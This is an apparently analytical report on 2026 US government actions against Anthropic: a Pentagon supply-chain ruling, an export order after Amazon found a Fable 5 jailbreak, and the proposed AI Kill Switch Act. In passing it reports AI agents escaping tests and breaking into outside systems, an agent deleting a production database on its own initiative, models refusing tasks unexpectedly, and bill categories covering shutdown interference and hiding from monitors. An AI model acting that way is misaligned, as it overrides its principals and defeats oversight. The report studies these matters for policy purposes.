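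These incidents look like weak evidence of a plan to sabotage the military. They are better evidence that Claude might unexpectedly refuse a task, which the majority thought was enough under its reading of the statute. Anthropic had argued that Congress was concerned with malicious actors, but the majority held that a person can "manipulate" a system without a bad motive, because the word can mean to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it. To "deny" can likewise mean to decline to allow something. The relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

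The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and given the company a fair chance to contest it afterwards. On free speech, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding from its text and history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's "sterilized definition", any contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

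The law's history supports Henderson. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic notes that senators justified the law by citing Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. To Anthropic's knowledge, nobody had used § 4713 before, and the government had used the wider Act only against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute but "an adversary" in the older one. But Congress also listed "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious additions, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list based on the specific words before it.

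Anthropic also argued that the situation was not urgent enough to justify skipping the normal 30-day notice period, because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and continued to negotiate. The department could have given notice, read Anthropic's reply and still removed Claude on the same schedule. The secretary himself had set the deadline, which weakens any argument the department might make that it needed to stop new contracts at once.

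### How both decisions can stand

The courts were reviewing different legal actions. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over § 4713, so Lin could not have struck down that designation. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

| Measure | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful |
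| § 3252 designation | Lin found it unlawful |
| § 4713 designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Together, the rulings let a civilian agency buy Claude and let an aircraft manufacturer use it for marketing copy, but not on a Pentagon contract. For Anthropic's military business, the loss on § 4713 largely cancels the benefit of the win on § 3252. The win matters most for the rest of the government and for companies that do both military and civilian work.

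Some contractors may avoid Claude even for work unrelated to defence. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in one office must be able to prove that none of that work reached a defence project, and banning Claude everywhere may be cheaper.

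The different statutory wording explains most of the courts' disagreement about what counts as a risk, but not their disagreement about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, yet Lin found that he made the § 3252 designation because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he made the § 4713 designation because Anthropic refused to sign. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court took the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo, as Lin had.

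Considering the measures separately partly reconciles the findings. Anthropic's refusal might have led the Pentagon to exclude it even if Amodei had said nothing in public. A quiet refusal seems much less likely to have led the president to ban Claude from the Treasury, or Hegseth to forbid aircraft manufacturers from using it for marketing. Lin considered all of these measures, and their breadth was an important part of her reasoning.

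The courts also gave officials different amounts of deference on security. Lin accepted that she owed them some, but looked for evidence that Anthropic might interfere. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that predicting interference was largely the secretary's responsibility. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, had paused an appeal against Lin's March injunction to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Lin on retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the question.

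### An unelected veto, or a seller's terms

Hegseth said Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Michael called it an "operational veto". This is partly an argument about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more moderately for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". His brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic.

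"Veto" is mostly the wrong word for Anthropic's power under the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with Claude, so it could not have stopped a forbidden use as it happened. If it found out later, it could have sued or refused to supply the next model. The contract could still have constrained the military, because officials are supposed to keep their contracts. Before approving an intelligence task, a commander's lawyers might have had to decide whether it amounted to "mass surveillance", and a cautious lawyer could have rejected a task the law allowed.

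Michael's best evidence came from a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to his declaration, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions. But "veto" is a fair word for this narrow arrangement, because it would have let an executive decide, perhaps in the middle of an operation, whether the military could use Claude for something lawful.

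Restrictions trained into the model can stop a task immediately, without any executive's involvement, and neither side can always predict when they will. Testing before deployment reduces this risk but cannot cover every request. But the department faces the same risk with every AI supplier, including one that has agreed to allow all lawful uses, because any large model can refuse or misunderstand a request.

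Anthropic answers the veto argument by saying that a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else. It told the D.C. Circuit that it was not trying to make the department buy from it, and listed the department's ordinary options, such as ending a contract for convenience, changing its terms or asking a main contractor to drop a subcontractor. Hegseth himself had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

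This answer is strong as long as other suppliers are good enough and will accept the Pentagon's terms. It has some weaknesses:

- Replacing a model takes time. Officials had described Claude as "far and away the best" available, and the Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove it. A vendor's limits bind a military in the meantime.
- The Pentagon often buys from a contractor that has built Claude into its own product. The government said its ordinary powers did not deal adequately with this. Lin replied that existing rules restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has formally barred. But those rules make an exception for standard commercial products, and the government needs a recognised reason to bar a company in the first place.
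- If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have no other vendor to choose. The companies together would then be setting military policy, whether they meant to or not.

The subcontractor problem is the best practical reason for using a supply-chain statute. Michael did not mention it in his memo, which suggests that it was not the department's reason at the time. The department might also have solved the problem with a clause in new contracts forbidding the use of Claude, without declaring Anthropic a danger to national security.

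The Pentagon's alternative also has an accountability problem. If a contract permits "all lawful uses", the department's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Amodei worried that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, wants Congress to write the rules instead. A statute would apply to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, whereas a vendor's terms stop applying when the Pentagon switches to another vendor.

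### The trade groups and the rehearing petition

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members did not know what to do about products they had built with Claude's help, and feared that the government could treat them the same way "without any prior 'findings or process'", as Lin summarised their brief. Four technology associations, including TechNet and CCIA, also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit with the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

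After losing there, CCIA warned that the court had turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way for officials to pressure suppliers. Many technology companies restrict how customers use their products. Microsoft, for example, bans mass surveillance and enforced that ban against the Israeli military. On the majority's reading, a secretary who found such a term unreasonable could arguably call Microsoft a supply-chain risk too. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that milder measures would not work, but those conditions did not prevent Anthropic's designation.

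The ruling also gives companies a reason to hide their objections until after they sign. Anthropic's lawyers had argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint. A supplier with doubts about a military use may now do the same to avoid a designation, and officials would learn less about how its products might fail.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense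 Supply Risk Ban*.

No decision from the full court on whether to rehear the case had emerged by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent without second-guessing the Pentagon about security, because they would only have to decide that "manipulate" implies deceit.

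## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On the evening of June 12, 2026, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on a 2018 export statute. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone that evening, including Americans, and most users did not regain access until July 1.

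### Amazon's finding and the Friday deadline

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the general public and used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block any request that looked like hacking.

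Amazon's researchers tested Fable and found a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing people familiar with Amazon, reported that Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him. At least four other companies reportedly raised concerns with officials too.

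On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before suggested that exporting Fable was a security threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused the request and had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to Rozenshtein. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" had triggered the export controls (Lawrence, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because if Anthropic spent the 90 minutes arguing that the jailbreak was minor, officials could easily have taken that as a refusal.

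The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's best products disappeared. That is evidence that Jassy was sincere in raising the alarm, but it does not show that the jailbreak was dangerous.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not order a shutdown. His letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported the models to any country or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown in several steps:

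1. The department treated using a model as receiving it. On this view, Anthropic exported Fable to France whenever someone in Paris typed a question.
2. Under the deemed-export rule, the same applied inside the United States. A Canadian engineer working in Ohio counted as an export to Canada. Only citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt.
3. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence too. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
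4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. An internet address suggests where someone is but not which passport they hold. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that even indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export.
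5. The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Serving nobody was the only sure way to avoid serving a foreigner.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been much simpler, but it would not have stopped the engineer in Ohio from using the models. Given a few weeks, Anthropic might have kept serving American businesses that could vouch for their staff.

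Each step moved the order further from its aim. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

| | Who it covered |
|---|---|
| The danger Lutnick named | Military intelligence users in certain countries |
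| The licence requirement | Every foreign national and foreign company, anywhere |
| The shutdown | Everyone |

The government chose to apply the restriction to all foreigners rather than only to spies working for a few countries. Anthropic then cut off Americans as well, but officials had given the company only hours to find an alternative.

### The statute and the letter

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter and cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the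 department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

The second authority fits the stated danger but not the order's scope. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country, though the firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear.

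The order was also weak on procedure. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether he had followed that procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer describes the bureau's usual practice with such letters but does not explain why the Act's procedure would not apply.

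The largest legal question was whether using a model over the internet is an export. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown noted that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat does not release a model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code.

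Commerce's best answer would probably be distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has often complained that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation may be a more practical threat than that comparison suggests, but it would be a much better reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts than to stop the engineer in Ohio from asking one question.

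Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers. The legal case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since a person who has the weights has the technology.

Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

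### How much the jailbreak revealed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reran the work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

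Anthropic ran these tests itself, but at least one outside expert also doubted that the finding was serious. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire. If a Chinese model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable did not deprive Chinese intelligence of that ability.

This is a good answer to what Amazon showed, but officials also had to consider what Amazon had not yet found. Fable has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and a minor way around them might have been a sign that a major one was possible. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. On June 12, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had found a universal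 jailbreak for Fable but that someone probably would eventually.

Anthropic replied that it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests, so a small leak usually lets through only harmless work. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because, when members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he cited the same centre as the part of the department that does such assessments. He also insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

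The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, but the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Another report suggested that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Tech Policy Press notes that it came from a single source. Anthropic says officials never raised this.

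If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos, blocking a jailbreak in Fable would not have solved their problem. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the government had still given no official explanation nearly a week after the order. Outsiders therefore could not tell what danger Anthropic had to remove, and the company may not have known either.

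### The voluntary scheme of June 2

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release. A developer could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency would assign after classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

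Trump's order specifies that nothing in its section on vetting authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. But another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick did not formally contradict the order when he required a licence under the 2018 Act ten days later.

Fable had already been through something like the voluntary process. American and British officials reviewed it before release, according to CEPA, and a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the US government had approved its deployment. Other developers might reasonably wonder how much protection such a review offers. Kessler gave them a different reason to take part when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers may therefore join to avoid an export order, which would make the process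 less than entirely voluntary.

### A lawful process or a fast one

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

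Anthropic had a commercial interest in a slower procedure, especially since it had just filed to sell shares to the public. But the company had asked for a law before the government acted against it, and the letter fell well short of what the company wanted. Officials had described their evidence only verbally. Lutnick had not explained what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The four House members, two from each party, asked who would decide that and whether the department had tested competing models to the same standard.

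There is still a serious case for acting quickly and in secret. A public hearing on a dangerous jailbreak would give attackers time to use it, and publishing the evidence might teach them how. Anthropic could restore its models within weeks, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid might do lasting damage, so officials who are unsure how dangerous a jailbreak is have reason to stop the model first. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, lends this view some support by doubting that developers can ever produce a permanent fix.

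But Reinsch doesn't conclude that strict controls work, because he thinks they encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as earlier American restrictions on satellites and encryption did. Taking a model offline can also directly reduce security, because some of the people who lose access were using it to find and fix flaws.

The argument for speed supports an emergency order better than an open-ended one. It also gives officials little reason to withhold their evidence from Anthropic, which had already heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. Congress could let officials stop a model the same evening but require them to show a judge their evidence, privately if necessary, within about ten days. That would keep nearly all the speed. Under the June order, the models could have stayed offline indefinitely without any outside body examining the evidence.

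### The terms of the models' return

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick instead.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Approving whole organisations avoided the need to check each user's nationality. Fable remained under the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

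He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models
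- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The company acknowledged that the change would interrupt harmless coding work more often.

The department reserved the right to reconsider a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for reconsidering and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret, so customers could lose access to the models again because Anthropic broke a term they had never seen.

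The government gained a repaired classifier from the dispute, along with commitments from Anthropic that extend to future models, although the June 12 letter covered only two. Anthropic also publicly promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, and computing power for government research. Much of this resembles what the executive order had made voluntary. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos to other partners, but it said it was coordinating with officials on which ones could have it.

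OpenAI accepted similar limits without a public order. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Customers, security experts and allies

Legion, a litigation software start-up that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority and that an AI model counts as informational material, which some federal laws protect from trade restrictions. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer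 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on the order.

Spencer Fane now advises companies to prepare for the sudden loss of a model by arranging a substitute and by settling in their contracts who bears the cost. Ordinary service agreements cover short outages, and a very long one might justify ending the contract, but the government's 18-day suspension fell between the two.

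Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nvidia was among the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos, so some signatories were defending a tool their own companies used, which gave them an interest in the outcome but also direct knowledge of what defenders were losing. According to R Street Institute, a researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings called the order an "own goal" for national defence. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, showed that a less capable Claude model could already help him take over a machine with ransomware. This supports Anthropic's claim that the order singled out Fable for an ability other models shared, but it also suggests that those models could help attackers.

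Axios reported that the order disrupted American allies' cyber defences. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) described a similar reaction beyond Europe. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

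Christakis disagrees with the lawmakers in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the shutdown hit American users just as hard. But a European hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it whatever the motive. The order showed that Washington could cut off an allied country without intending to, and the allies had no part in the talks that restored their access.

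### Stopping a model without a new law

The government took two of the world's most capable models offline in under five hours with a letter whose legal basis many specialists doubted. It didn't have to win in court because Anthropic, facing criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and heavy losses if it waited for a judge, complied and negotiated. A settlement then ended the customer's lawsuit before a court had tested the department's legal theory. Officials could use the same method again, and another developer would have similar reasons to comply.

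The method works best against an American company that keeps its weights on its own servers. It could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and the export regulations make an exception for software that is already widely available. It also shuts a model down for everyone only if the company cannot identify its foreign users, because export law gives the Commerce Department no power to stop Americans in the United States from using an American model. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter and kept Fable running for Americans.

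An official who thought a model was dangerous to everyone would therefore need a different power. Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick, proposed such a power in July in the AI Kill Switch Act. Greenberg Traurig has told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies build them, the next export order may cut off foreigners but leave the model available to U.S. citizens.

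## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had escaped from a test and broken into the software-sharing site Hugging Face. The bill also responds to the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that officials had to improvise with a trade law that let them choose only between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and he argues that procedures should be set before an emergency.

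### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, the same figure as in California's SB 1047. The bill applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through an API or a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

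In the hypothetical case, the act would cover Alder if Wren earned enough. It would not cover Borel for renting machines to Alder, but it would if Borel sold access to Wren under the Borel name and earned $500 million that way. The department might then have to order both companies to stop Wren.

The revenue test has a drafting problem. The company must have earned the $500 million from "such technology", which a lawyer could read to mean only the particular system at issue. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, so on that reading the law would not cover it for at least several months. Lieu and Moran surely meant the combined revenue from all of a company's covered models.

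The Department of Homeland Security could change the bill's two thresholds by rule. Acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would have to consider the burden on small businesses, among other things, but the bill sets no limit on how far it could move the thresholds.

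The bill as written does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lieu told CNBC that they are "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like once they are on the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He did not rule out adding them to the reporting system later. SB 1047 ended up with a similar exclusion after months of argument. The exclusion matters more in 2026 than it did in 2024 because the Chinese company Moonshot's open models are catching up with the American models the bill would cover.

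### The switch and the order to use it

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the model down

The sponsors also say the bill requires the ability to slow a model down. Under the bill's text, the department only has to consider requiring this, as part of a "graduated" set of measures that could include limiting the model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an older version.

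A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds of covered incident. One is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill has no shorter deadline for urgent cases, while California's SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours if lives are at risk.

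Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would check that it had, inspecting the site if necessary.

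Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible. This protects the company's investment and lets investigators study the model, but somebody could still steal the weights.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary does not reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer before petitioning, and it does not prevent the court from suspending the order, but the same court deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic in September.

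An order would not expire. The secretary would not have to say what would end it, which was one of the main complaints about the June export order. The bill also provides no compensation for the company or its customers, even if a court later finds that the secretary was wrong. A company could sue under the Constitution's rule that the government must pay for property it takes, but courts have often refused to apply that rule when officials stop a dangerous activity.

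### What defiance would cost

A company can be fined up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to build the switch, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. Officials must give the company notice and a chance to be heard before fining it, and must consider its good faith and past violations.

How much these fines hurt depends on the company's size. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day.

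| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine | $20 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 1.5 days' revenue | Nearly 15 days' revenue |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | A tenth of a day's revenue | One day's revenue |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | A fiftieth of a day's revenue | A fifth of a day's revenue |

Fines would equal a year's revenue for the smallest covered company after 25 days of defying a shutdown order. The largest company in the table might lose less by defying the order than by obeying it. If one model brought in half its revenue, shutting that model down would cost $50 million a day in lost sales, while the fine for leaving it on would be $20 million a day.

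The department can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a judge can punish a company that ignores the order. A big company would have to explain to its customers why it kept running a model the government had declared dangerous. Still, basing the fine on revenue, much as SB 1047 based its fines on training costs, would treat large and small companies more evenly.

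The bill is lenient about switches that fail. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that received a shutdown order and found its switch did not work could therefore have a month to repair it and avoid up to $600 million in fines. This grace period makes sense for a late report or a faulty log, but much less sense for a switch needed in an emergency.

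### Why the bill would have missed the incidents behind it

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face breach and by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text would apparently not have covered either case.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its covered incidents. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI stated that the Hugging Face breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, and the agent relied partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted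 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out both gaps.

The department could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still running. The department could extend the law to unreleased models by rule, because it may update the definition of covered technology, but it has no similar power over the definition of a covered incident.

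Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into outside systems during testing. Lieu cites these cases as reasons to pass the bill quickly, but the testing exception might exclude them too. The bill needs some exception, because otherwise every successful red-team exercise would be a reportable incident that could lead to a shutdown. Congress could limit the exception to what happens inside the test, so that it stops applying once a model reaches someone else's computers.

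The sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the secretary may act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". In June, nothing had happened yet with Fable, but officials feared what users might do with it after Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards. A jailbroken model arguably pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, but the Amazon researchers were testing Fable, so the exception would probably apply again. Officials with the same fear would still have to rely on export law.

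In other respects the definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario need not involve death, damage or danger. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April because it had decided on its own to fix a credential mismatch. If the agent ran on a covered model, this could well be a covered incident. Developers might have to report many such mistakes, and the secretary could in principle issue an order after any of them, provided only that the order was proportionate.

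### Who can judge an emergency

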